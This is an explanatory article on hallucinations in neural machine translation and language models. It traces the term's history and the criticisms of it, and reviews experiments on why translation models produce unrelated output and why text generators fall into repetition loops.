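*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) turned the word into a technical term for this. Later papers usually cite the paper as Lee and colleagues, after co-author Katherine Lee. Its experiments showed that translation models could produce translations "completely untethered from the source material, which we term hallucinations". Liberman had applied the word to neural translation more than a year earlier, although "which we term" reads like a coinage.

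This paper is from 2018, as its submissions date from autumn of that year. Some accounts give the year as 2017, possibly because Google's publication page lists the paper under the 2018 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference that took its submissions in autumn 2017.

By then, the "dog" and "ag" outputs had been in the news. The paper's abstract mentions neither Google Translate nor the press coverage, so it gives no direct evidence that those outputs influenced the paper. It does describe hallucinations as "easy to find with a simple search", which could refer to the examples people were posting online or to a program that searches for inputs that trigger the failure. Researchers at Google probably knew about a widely reported fault in a Google product, so an influence is plausible, but that does not show where they got the problem or its name.

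Their definition compares the output only with the source. When Google Translate turned repeated "ag" into text about 150,000 sons of Gershon, the output was a hallucination because nothing in the input mentioned Gershon. It would still have been one if the number had matched the Bible. An accurate translation of a false sentence is not a hallucination.

### From summaries to chatbots

This comparison with the source became harder to maintain as the word spread to other tasks. In automatic summarisation, the source is the article that the software shortens. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues credit Maynez and colleagues (2020) with an early distinction between two kinds of hallucination in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something a reader cannot verify from it. Suppose an article reports that a company moved from Leeds to York. If the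 summary has the company moving to Leeds, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it adds that the company makes bicycles, the hallucination is extrinsic, even if the company does make them.

Chatbots often answer questions without a source. If someone asks a chatbot who invented the zip, there is no article or recording to check the answer against, so people check it against the facts. When Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, the company warned that the chatbot was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". This definition depends on whether a statement is true rather than whether it agrees with a source. It would exclude the bicycle company's true but unsupported detail and include a false answer to a question that came with no source.

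In November 2022, Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific writing, carried a warning that language models are "prone to hallucinate text". OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and newspapers soon needed a word for its mistakes. A New York Times article of 10 January 2023, quoted by Grammarphobia, said that researchers call this "generation of untruths" hallucination. Its example was a chatbot that might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk. No standard dictionary had recorded the new sense by that spring, but the Cambridge Dictionary added it later in 2023.

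Researchers in other fields took up the word at the same time and gave it many meanings. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 documents that defined AI hallucination. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers on hallucination in language processing and counted 31 ways of framing it. Of these papers, 87 tried to measure hallucination but only 44 defined it, so at least 43 tried to measure it without defining it.

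### Objections and rival words

The best-known objection to the term "hallucination" is that it implies perception. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, two biologists, argued in Undark in April 2023 that a language model has no sense impressions and so cannot have false ones. Søren Østergaard and colleagues made a similar argument in Schizophrenia Bulletin. As Maleki and colleagues summarise it, they held that a model's errors come from its data and prompts, not from the absence of a stimulus. They also objected that the word stigmatises people with schizophrenia by naming a software fault after a symptom of their illness.

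Those who defend the word also start from the medical definition. According to Maleki and colleagues, a large survey by Ji and colleagues drew on a definition of hallucination as a percept in a waking person "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus". Ji and colleagues based the analogy on something unreal seeming real. The analogy suits transcription better than it suits chatbots. When Whisper writes a sentence over silence, its audio input contains no speech, but the output looks as if it did. Østergaard's point about stimuli is weaker here, though Whisper still does not experience anything. The objection about stigma applies equally to every use of the word.

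Bergstrom and Ogbunu thought "confabulation" was a better psychiatric term than "hallucination". It means filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intent to deceive, and they thought chatbots' falsehoods similarly covered gaps in training data. But they noted that both words describe a malfunction in medicine, whereas a chatbot that gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion is producing a plausible reply, as its designers built it to do. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay rejects "confabulation" too. He argues that it means lying in everyday use and the product of a cognitive disorder in technical use, so it has the same flaws as "hallucination" or worse ones.

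Bergstrom and Ogbunu preferred the word "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it, a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. They answered the objection that bullshitting requires an intention, which software lacks, by saying that the intention can belong to the people who design a model to impress its users without taking care to make it accurate. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended the same word in a 2024 journal article. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true, because it never tries to represent the world.

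That argument doesn't apply well to translation. Because of its training, a translation model's correct outputs usually depend on the source rather than on luck. "Bullshit" might describe what Google Translate wrote for repeated "ag", but it would be a strange name for the service's ordinary translations.

Pearson likes "bullshit" for a different reason. He argues that "hallucination" presents false statements as exceptions to a generally reliable report of reality, although a chatbot produces true and false statements in the same way. The writer Naomi Klein had gone further and accused the industry of choosing a word that flatters its machines. Pearson was sympathetic but found that the history does not support her claim, since Tait used the word to criticise a program and researchers in image processing used it for everything their software added. Pearson suggests returning to the image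 researchers' sense, in which all of a model's output is hallucinated and some of it happens to be correct.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They call them "mental metaphors", which borrow from human perception, thought or action, and argue that none helps anyone understand why a chatbot gets facts wrong. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* argues that "hallucination" obscures a technical flaw and slows work on more reliable systems. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Nanna Inie, who have criticised human-like descriptions of AI generally, proposed "undesirable output" in 2026. This term avoids referring to a mind, but it also covers insults, spelling mistakes and answers that are too long, so a researcher counting invented sentences would still need another word for them.

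"Hallucination" has begun to have the same problem. The programmer Simon Willison agrees with Mike Caulfield, who developed a method for checking online claims, that the term has become "nearly worthless" in discussions of language models. Caulfield observes that people now apply it to any mistake, though it used to mean something much stranger and less like human error.

Research on translation has kept closer to the stranger meaning, though its definitions also differ. Maleki and colleagues found hallucinations defined as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated", and the second could include a translation that is merely bad. All three describe how an output relates to its source, so a person who reads both languages can identify a hallucination without knowing whether the sentence is true. Work on neural translation added this narrower, checkable sense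 to a word that computer scientists had already used for more than three decades.

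## Why does a translation model write text unrelated to its source?

The Google Translate examples began with input that has no translation, but models can fail in the same way on ordinary sentences. Researchers can provoke these failures deliberately, which lets them change one thing at a time and see the effect. In the 2018 paper that made "hallucination" a technical term, Agarwal and colleagues took sentences that a model translated acceptably, inserted one extra token into each, and translated them again.

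### One inserted token

To test many sentences, they needed an automatic way to tell whether two translations had anything in common. They used a version of BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations. BLEU measures how many of an output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, w_n is the weight of that share (normally 1/4), and BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. The score runs from 0 to 1, although many papers multiply it by 100. According to *Hallucination*, a blog post that goes through the paper's method, the researchers set the weights to 1.0 for single words and 0.8 for pairs of words, and ignored longer sequences. With these weights as exponents, a ten-word output that shares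 five words and two of its nine word pairs with the reference scores 0.5 × (2/9)^0.8, or about 0.15.

The test had three steps:

1. Translate the sentence, and keep it only if the translation scores above 0.09 against the reference.
2. Insert one token at the beginning, at the end, just before the last token or at a random place in the middle. The token is one of the 100 most common, one of the 100 rarest, one of 100 in between, or a punctuation mark.
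3. Translate the new sentence and score the result against the model's first translation. A score below 0.01 counts as a hallucination.

The second threshold is strict. If two ten-word translations share only two adjacent words, they score about 0.03, too high to count.

The main model was a small relative of Google's 2016 system, with one encoder layer and two decoder layers. On a German-English test set, the researchers could make it hallucinate on 73% of sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A very small transformer hallucinated on about 15%, even though its ordinary translations scored slightly lower than those of the LSTM models. The researchers searched through hundreds of possible insertions, so these figures show how many sentences had at least one that caused a hallucination, not how often a typing mistake ruins a translation.

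Some outputs were fluent but unrelated to the source, and others were ungrammatical loops. The researchers also counted outputs that stayed mostly in German and those that jumped to the end of the sentence.

The token's position mattered. The blog post gives conflicting accounts of what happens when the token is at the beginning of the sentence, but Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, describe the beginning as the most reliable place to trigger a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a Romanian-English model. Inserting a token that stands for an unknown word often caused hallucinations, though less often the later the token came in the sentence. A common Romanian word in the same positions had less effect.

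Because the model and the rest of the sentence stay the same, this experiment shows that the inserted token causes the change. It doesn't explain why one token can have such a large effect. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the reason inside the network.

When a model translates normally, its attention weights shift from one part of the source to another as the output grows. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports that during hallucinations, the model relied on the same few source tokens at every step. The decoder then receives nearly the same average of source vectors for each word.

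Agarwal and colleagues also suspected that the decoder was unstable, so that a small difference at one step grew at the next. They tested this by replacing the LSTM cells with a type of cell that cannot behave chaotically, and hallucinations became significantly more common. This is evidence against instability as the main cause, but the replacement also changed other properties of the network, and Raunak and colleagues call the experiments on this point inconclusive.

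### Memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues at Microsoft distinguished two kinds of hallucination. A hallucination under perturbation appears when someone makes a small change to a source that the model otherwise translates well, while a natural hallucination appears with an unchanged source. They divided natural hallucinations into detached ones, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, and oscillatory ones, which are repetition loops. They treated untranslated and cut-off outputs as different faults.

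In the detached example, a German sentence about more rigorous inspections became English text that begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". In the oscillatory example, a sentence about producing 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a string of phrases about the United States.

For hallucinations under perturbation, they proposed that the vulnerable sentences are those the model has memorised. Training data contain many sentences that resemble few others. A network can learn general rules for common types of sentence, but it may have to store a rare one more or less whole. To measure this, Raunak and colleagues compared models that had a sentence pair in their training data with models that did not:

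$$\text{mem}(i) = \bar{M}_{\text{with } i} - \bar{M}_{\text{without } i}$$

M is the overlap between a model's translation of sentence i and the reference, and the bar means an average over models. If the average overlap is 0.95 for models trained on the pair and 0.25 for models trained without it, the memorisation value is 0.70. The researchers trained ten transformers, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 German-English pairs. "They have the same brain, and the same EEG" had a value of 0, because models that hadn't seen it in training translated it equally well. "Mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the reference "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94.

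They then took the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common words at the front of each sentence. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only 1 of the others. In total, 431 insertions caused hallucinations in the memorised sentences, compared with 1 in the others.

The size of this difference depends on the measure of overlap. Those figures use shared sequences of letters. With BLEU, 42 memorised sentences and 2 others led to hallucinations. When the researchers counted only translations that matched the reference exactly, a much coarser measure, the numbers were 8 and 4.

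The researchers controlled the inserted words but not which sentences the model memorised, so the link with memorisation is a correlation. Several of the most memorised sentences are also strange, containing arithmetic or the same word many times, and strange sentences might be fragile for reasons other than memorisation. The proposed mechanism is still plausible. A high memorisation value means that models translate the sentence poorly unless they have trained on it. If an extra word prevents the network from matching the sentence to the stored one, the model has little else to base a translation on.

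### Mismatched training pairs

To explain natural hallucinations, Raunak and colleagues studied errors in the training data. Developers collect sentence pairs from the web using software that matches sentences likely to be translations of each other, and some matches are wrong. The researchers trained one model on 160,000 ordinary pairs and four more on the same pairs plus 21,000 deliberately mismatched ones, about 12% of the total. The four sets of mismatched pairs differed only in whether the source sentences, the target sentences, both or neither repeated.

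They tested each model on 21 German sentences and identified the hallucinations by hand. The last column below gives the outputs, some shortened, for a sentence about an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future.

| Mismatched pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | "this is an unpleasant situation" |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations, no loops | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
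| 21 wrong translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
| The 21 test sentences, each paired with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 loops | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" |
| The 21 test sentences, each with one wrong translation, repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translation every time | "that is what she said." |

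When the training data paired the same few translations with many sources, the model learned to produce those translations for input of that general type. The 21 test sentences were not in this model's training data, but they came from the same collection as the mismatched sources. The line about the football player is good English because it was a complete sentence in the training data. The religious lines that Google Translate produced from nonsense input may have a similar origin, since Google's head of translation said the system tended to fall back on common training text.

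When one source had 1,000 different translations, it gave no information about which words should follow. A network trained on such pairs can do little better than favour words that are common in all kinds of sentences, and this model's output was full of phrases such as "the us" and "in the past", repeated in loops. Raunak and colleagues suggest that such pairs make the decoder unstable because it must produce many different outputs from the same encoder vectors.

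A wrong pair that repeated without variation did the least general harm, because the model memorized the wrong translation and the error had few ways to spread to other sentences.

The four models trained with mismatched pairs scored between 33.3 and 34.0 BLEU on an ordinary test set, and the model trained without them scored 33.7. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed the damage, as with word error rate in speech recognition.

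Of all the proposed causes, mismatched training pairs have the most direct experimental support, because the models differed only in the pairs the researchers added. The kind of mismatch also determined the kind of failure. But the effects were weaker from English to German, with 3, 2 and 10 failures compared with 7, 9 and 16 in the table. The test also used only 21 sentences, and real web data probably contain few sentences with 1,000 different wrong translations. The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause both kinds of natural hallucination, but a developer would still have to search the training data to show that they caused a particular hallucination.

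Hallucinations can also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train models on other models' output. In knowledge distillation, for example, one model retranslates the training sentences and a second model learns from the results. Raunak and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the number of hallucinations in a collection, mainly by finding identical translations of unrelated sources. It flagged 41 pairs in the original training data, 120 after a model trained without added mismatches retranslated the data, and 688 after the model that had learned to repeat a few translations retranslated it.

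### Writing from its own words

A translation model is trained to predict each word from the correct preceding words, but when it translates, it has to predict from the words it has already written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) proposed that it encourages hallucination, because a model can learn to rely too heavily on the preceding words.

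Wang and Sennrich tested this on text from outside the model's field, where earlier work had found many hallucinations. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had identified fluent but unrelated translations as a key reason neural systems do badly on unfamiliar types of text. Wang and Sennrich trained German-English models on medical documents and tested them on software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the outputs, and a translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to its source.

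The models hallucinated in 1–2% of sentences on medical text and 33–35% on the other four types of text. A subtitle meaning "We found him" became "Do not pass it." A line from the Koran, which tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, became "Do not drive or use machines," a standard warning in medicine leaflets that shares only the word "not" with the source.

To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich gave the models further training with a method called minimum risk training. The model writes several translations of its own for each source, and training lowers the expected loss over them:

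$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \sum_{\tilde{y} \in S(x)} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, D is the training data, and S(x) is a sample of four translations the model writes for source x. The probabilities P̃ are scaled so that the four add up to 1, and the loss Δ is 1 minus the BLEU score against the reference y. For example, with only two translations, suppose an unrelated one has probability 0.7 and loss 1.0, and a good one has probability 0.3 and loss 0.2. The risk is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and moving probability to the good translation lowers the risk.

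With minimum risk training, out-of-field hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly the cause. But minimum risk training both trains the model on its own output and scores whole translations instead of single tokens, and either change could have reduced the hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations also remained, so exposure bias cannot be the only cause.

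A second measurement shows how a wrong start can lead to a wholly unrelated sentence. For each out-of-field source, Wang and Sennrich calculated the probability that the ordinary model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so if the decoder starts a medical sentence by mistake, later steps barely penalize finishing it. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two. With medical sources, the first words of the correct translation had a much larger advantage, which made a wrong start less likely.

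This also explains why widening a beam search can increase hallucinations. With the better of the two ordinary models, out-of-field hallucinations rose from 27% when the decoder kept one candidate to 33% with four and 39% with fifty. A wider beam is more likely to keep an unrelated opening that scores badly at first and catches up later. Agarwal and colleagues had found fewer hallucinations under beam search than under greedy decoding, but their test inserted a token into sentences that the model could otherwise translate. For such sentences, a wider search may help the model recover the right opening.

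### The source's share in each word

If a decoder can continue a sentence without regard to the source, one would expect hallucinated words to depend little on it. A toy example with invented numbers shows what that means. Suppose a model translates the German "Wir treffen uns am Dienstag" as "We meet on Tuesday". One can compare the probability of each word when the decoder has the source with its probability when the source is blank, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

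| Word | With the source | With a blank source | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 0.90 | 0.05 | ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 |
| "on" | 0.42 | 0.40 | ln(0.42/0.40) = 0.05 |

The source determines the word "Tuesday", but the decoder would probably have written "on" whatever the source was. If hallucinations come from a decoder that ignores its source, every word in them should depend as little on the source as "on" does.

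Xu and colleagues tested this idea on real hallucinations with a different measure, layerwise relevance propagation. It starts from the probability of an output token and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the inputs at each layer. At the end, each source token x_i and each earlier output token y_j has a share R_t in the token at step t, and the shares add up to 1:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

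The researchers collected hallucinations by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a token at the front of English sentences, then translating them into Chinese. This produced 2,200 pairs, each containing a good translation and a hallucination. In one pair, the model translated a passage about Republicans living abroad correctly, but when a few letters were missing, it produced a notice that administrators may delete comments.

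The source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. But most of that share came from a few source tokens, especially at the beginning of the sentence, and the decoder relied on nearly the same tokens for every output word. In good translations, the contributing tokens changed as the output progressed.

The 2020 study of source and target contributions, which introduced this measure to translation, had found the opposite. The source's share fell when researchers forced the model to continue from a random, unrelated opening. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports something similar. When researchers inserted an unknown token into the output rather than into the source, the model largely ignored the source in the hallucinations that followed. These findings are compatible if unrelated output has more than one cause. Damage to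 the output so far can lead the decoder to neglect the source, while damage to the source can leave it fixed on a few tokens. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and two different measures.

Xu and colleagues also checked the older finding about attention, using attention weights instead of layerwise relevance. Repetitive hallucinations had the expected concentrated, unchanging pattern, but fluent ones had the opposite. Attention weights record what the decoder receives from each source token, which later layers can still discard. They also found no support for a similar idea, that hallucinating models focus on the marker at the end of the source. The marker's share was 10.8% in hallucinations and 11.2% in good translations.

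The unchanging pattern also appeared in natural hallucinations. A small classifier trained on the artificial examples could recognise natural ones in two language pairs, but it did much worse without the measure of how much the pattern changed. The pattern is a symptom and has not been shown to be a cause, because Xu and colleagues did not force a model to rely on a few source tokens to see whether it would then hallucinate. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022) has the same limit. It found that hallucinations often occurred together with weaknesses in the encoder, particularly in the vectors it assigns to individual tokens, and in the attention between encoder and decoder. Attention also corrected some of the encoder's errors, so the effects of the two weaknesses did not simply add up.

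### How often does it happen with ordinary sentences?

Hallucinations are rare when the language has plenty of training data and the type of text is familiar, so a person would have to read thousands of good translations to find a few. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) presents 3,415 translations with human annotations, but the researchers selected them with programs that flag suspicious output, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often hallucinations occur.

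Xu and colleagues translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and ran combinations of detectors over the results. The best combination flagged 12 translations, of which 10 (83%) were hallucinations. This gives a rough lower limit of 0.1% on the hallucination rate, because the detectors may have missed others.

Translation models hallucinate much more often in languages with little training data. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, studied over 100 language pairs with M2M-100, a family of models that Facebook AI trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages. The models hallucinated mainly in low-resource languages and when translating out of English. In the preprint, the researchers put the rate "well above 10%" for some directions. Some of the output was toxic, and they could trace it to patterns in the training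 data.

They also repeated the perturbation test on translations from English into 31 languages, with misspellings, wrong capitals and common words inserted at the front. For each language, they used only the fifth of sentences that all the models together translated best. The preprint gives these average rates:

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource languages | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
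| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | not disclosed | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

These rates are far below the 73% that Agarwal and colleagues reported, but the two tests were very different. Agarwal and colleagues tried hundreds of insertions per sentence on a small model, while Guerreiro and colleagues introduced a few typical errors into sentences that large models had translated well. Guerreiro and colleagues also had people check more than 200 translations, and over 85% of those that the automatic test had flagged as hallucinations contained material detached from the source.

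In the M2M models, more training data was associated with fewer hallucinations, but larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. The largest of the three models had the highest hallucination rate in low-resource languages. Sentences that a model originally translated very well were almost as likely to lead to hallucinations as those it translated adequately; the correlation between original translation quality and hallucination was between −0.03 and −0.01.

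SMaLL100 was trained to imitate the largest M2M model but had a lower hallucination rate than that model in low- and mid-resource languages. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest two reasons. SMaLL100's decoder has fewer layers, which may make it rely more on the encoder, and SMaLL100 was trained on equal amounts of data for each language pair. The first reason would fit the view that a powerful decoder can produce fluent text while using little of the source. But the two models differ in both respects, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

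Large language models such as ChatGPT failed differently. They learn mostly from monolingual text rather than translated pairs, and people ask them for translations in ordinary words. ChatGPT hallucinated most often in mid-resource languages, not low-resource ones. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, it produced no loops in the perturbation test. Its failures included output in the wrong language, extra text after the translation, and refusals, such as a reply that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Some of these are not hallucinations in the usual sense. For example, a faithful translation into the wrong language scores close to zero on BLEU, but all its content comes from the source.

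The published version adds GPT-4, which hallucinated less than the other models in low-resource languages. Almost all of the GPT models' hallucinations disappeared when the researchers sampled more translations of the same sentence. Under their default settings, these models choose each token partly at random, so a translation often failed by chance rather than because the model could not translate the sentence. The researchers ran these tests between March and June 2023, and the rates describe those two models rather than the ones people use for translation today.

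## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

Raunak and colleagues made a translation model loop by training it on sentences that each had many conflicting translations. This shows one way a loop can start, but not why a model keeps repeating a phrase once it has started. Most research on this question uses text-only language models, which continue a text and have no source to translate or transcribe. These models also loop, so problems with the source cannot be the whole explanation.

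### Repeated input and repeated output

If the input repeats, repetition in the output may be correct. In Liberman's April 2017 lists on Language Log, Google Translate turned many copies of the Japanese には, which can mean "to", into lines with long runs of "To To To". A reader who repeated a Chinese character got "hair" and then "Hairy hairy". These outputs are bad English, but they aren't repetition loops, because the repetition comes from the source.

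Repeated input can also produce text that doesn't repeat. For example, a translation system turned 19 copies of "dog" into a warning about the end times, when a faithful translation would have kept repeating the word.

Ordinary input can end in a loop as well, as Raunak and colleagues' sentence about pizzas did.

Some outputs combine invented text with repetition that has some basis in the source. Longer runs of には, for example, produced the invented phrase "There are no items" followed by a long run of "To".

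### A phrase that makes itself more likely

An autoregressive decoder takes its own output as input. If writing a phrase once makes the same phrase more probable next time, each repeat raises the chance of another. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has just written a phrase, and consider the probability that it writes the phrase ten more times in a row:

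| | 1st repeat | 2nd repeat | 3rd to 10th repeat | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.001 |
| Rising probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 each | 0.27 |

The first repeat is equally likely in both rows, but the full run of ten is over 250 times as likely in the second. These figures assume that the decoder picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the loop continues as long as each token of the phrase is the most probable next token.

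In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters, and found that the probability of a phrase increased with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases. This happened regardless of the phrase's length, and also with randomly sampled phrases.

They then had the model continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. They varied only the method of choosing tokens. One method raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, so lower temperatures are closer to greedy decoding.

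| How the decoder chose tokens | Passages that ended in repetition |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| At random from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| At random from the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of 0.95 | 0.36% |
| At random from all tokens | 0.22% |
| Human-written text | 0.28% |

Wider beams looped less mainly because they produced shorter passages. Choosing from all tokens avoided loops, but the text was often incoherent.

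Holtzman and colleagues showed that the model gives loops a much higher probability than normal writing, so a failure to find more probable text doesn't explain why greedy decoding and beam search loop. They calculated perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average probability of a token. It was 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy output, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.67. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good text regularly contains words that are hard to predict. A decoder that looks for the most probable text moves away from such writing.

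The model was the same in every row, so the decoding method matters. But the model produces the probabilities that favour loops, and random choice only makes the decoder less likely to follow them. *DharmaOCR* (2026), about models that read text from images of documents, warns against treating loops only as a decoding failure and argues that they have no single root cause.

### Words that many other words lead to

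Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, looked for the cause in language itself. They started with a Markov model, in which the probability of the next word depends only on the previous word. In their account, loops come from words with a high "inflow", meaning words that are very likely to follow many other words. If "the" usually follows "of", "in" and "on", the generated text soon comes back to "the", and each time it may repeat the words that followed before.

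They measure the tendency of a model to repeat with the quantity

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}\left(B^{2k}\right)}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here B is a table with the probability of each word following each other word, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, enough to go round a loop of k words twice. In a vocabulary of two words, if each word always leads to the other, as can happen with greedy decoding, ζn is 1, every term of the sum is 2, and R is infinite. If each word is instead followed by itself or the other with equal probability, ζn is 2, the terms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and R is 1.

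To test the theory, Fu and colleagues merged pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which lowers the inflow of the second word. In a translation model trained on 160,000 English-German sentence pairs, merging reduced the share of output in repeated fragments from 5.1% to 4.2%, while the BLEU score hardly changed (0.352 to 0.350). More merging reduced the share to 3.0% and BLEU to 0.340. Inflow therefore seems to contribute to repetition, though merging also changes the vocabulary in other ways.

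The Markov account can't explain a rise in the probability of a repeat. A model that looks back only one word gives a repeat the same probability even after writing the phrase five times, as in the constant row of the toy table. Fu and colleagues extend their result to other models by assuming that these deviate from the Markov probabilities at random, with an average deviation of zero. The rise that Holtzman and colleagues measured doesn't fit this assumption because it is a systematic deviation in one direction.

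### How strong is the feedback?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the rise in detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. (This is a different Xu from the author of the 2023 study of source contributions.) They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on over 100 million words of Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, fed each to the model 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

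One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of over 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. Even the random strings became more probable, so a sentence doesn't have to make sense for the effect to occur. But the probability rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so easily.

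People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row; only about 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy the word that followed the current words when they appeared earlier in the text. This helps with names and set phrases, which recur in a document, but it can make the model repeat itself when the earlier match is in the sentence it has just written.

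They also trained the model on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it when it gave a copy too high a probability compared with the one before. Duplicate sentences in its greedy output fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the feedback disappeared. This supports the idea that feedback sustains loops. However, two earlier training methods had cut duplicates by about half or more without removing the feedback, perhaps because they made the first repeat, which starts the feedback, less likely.

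### Copying inside the network

Transformers have a component, called an induction head, that does this kind of copying. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Calloway" and the latest token is "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "Calloway" records that "Mrs" came first. The induction head finds that vector and makes "Calloway" more probable as the next token.

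In a loop, every token has earlier copies, each followed by the same token, so every repetition gives an induction head another place to copy that next token from. This would produce the rising probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured, but the connection is plausible but unproven because they did not examine the inside of their model. Induction heads cannot explain Google Translate's loops of 2017, because the decoder that Google described in 2016 used attention only on the source. It carried its own earlier words forward in its LSTM layers, so feedback can arise in more than one type of network.

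A more general explanation is repetition in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops in a model's output and repetition in its training data. When they made models pay less attention to repeated words during training, loops became much less common. They argue that earlier remedies based on inflow or feedback all work because they penalise repetition in the training data.

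It may seem odd that rare repetition in training could have such a strong effect. A second toy calculation shows how it can. Suppose that 1 training text in 1,000 repeats a phrase forever, while in all the others each repeat has a probability of 0.3. An ideal predictor has to estimate which type of text it is reading:

| Repeats so far | Probability that the text is the endless type | Probability of another repeat |
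|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

After ten repeats, almost the only texts that still fit are those that repeat endlessly, so another repeat is nearly certain. The predictor is right about the text it has seen, but when that text is the model's own output, a few chance repeats look like evidence of an endless text.

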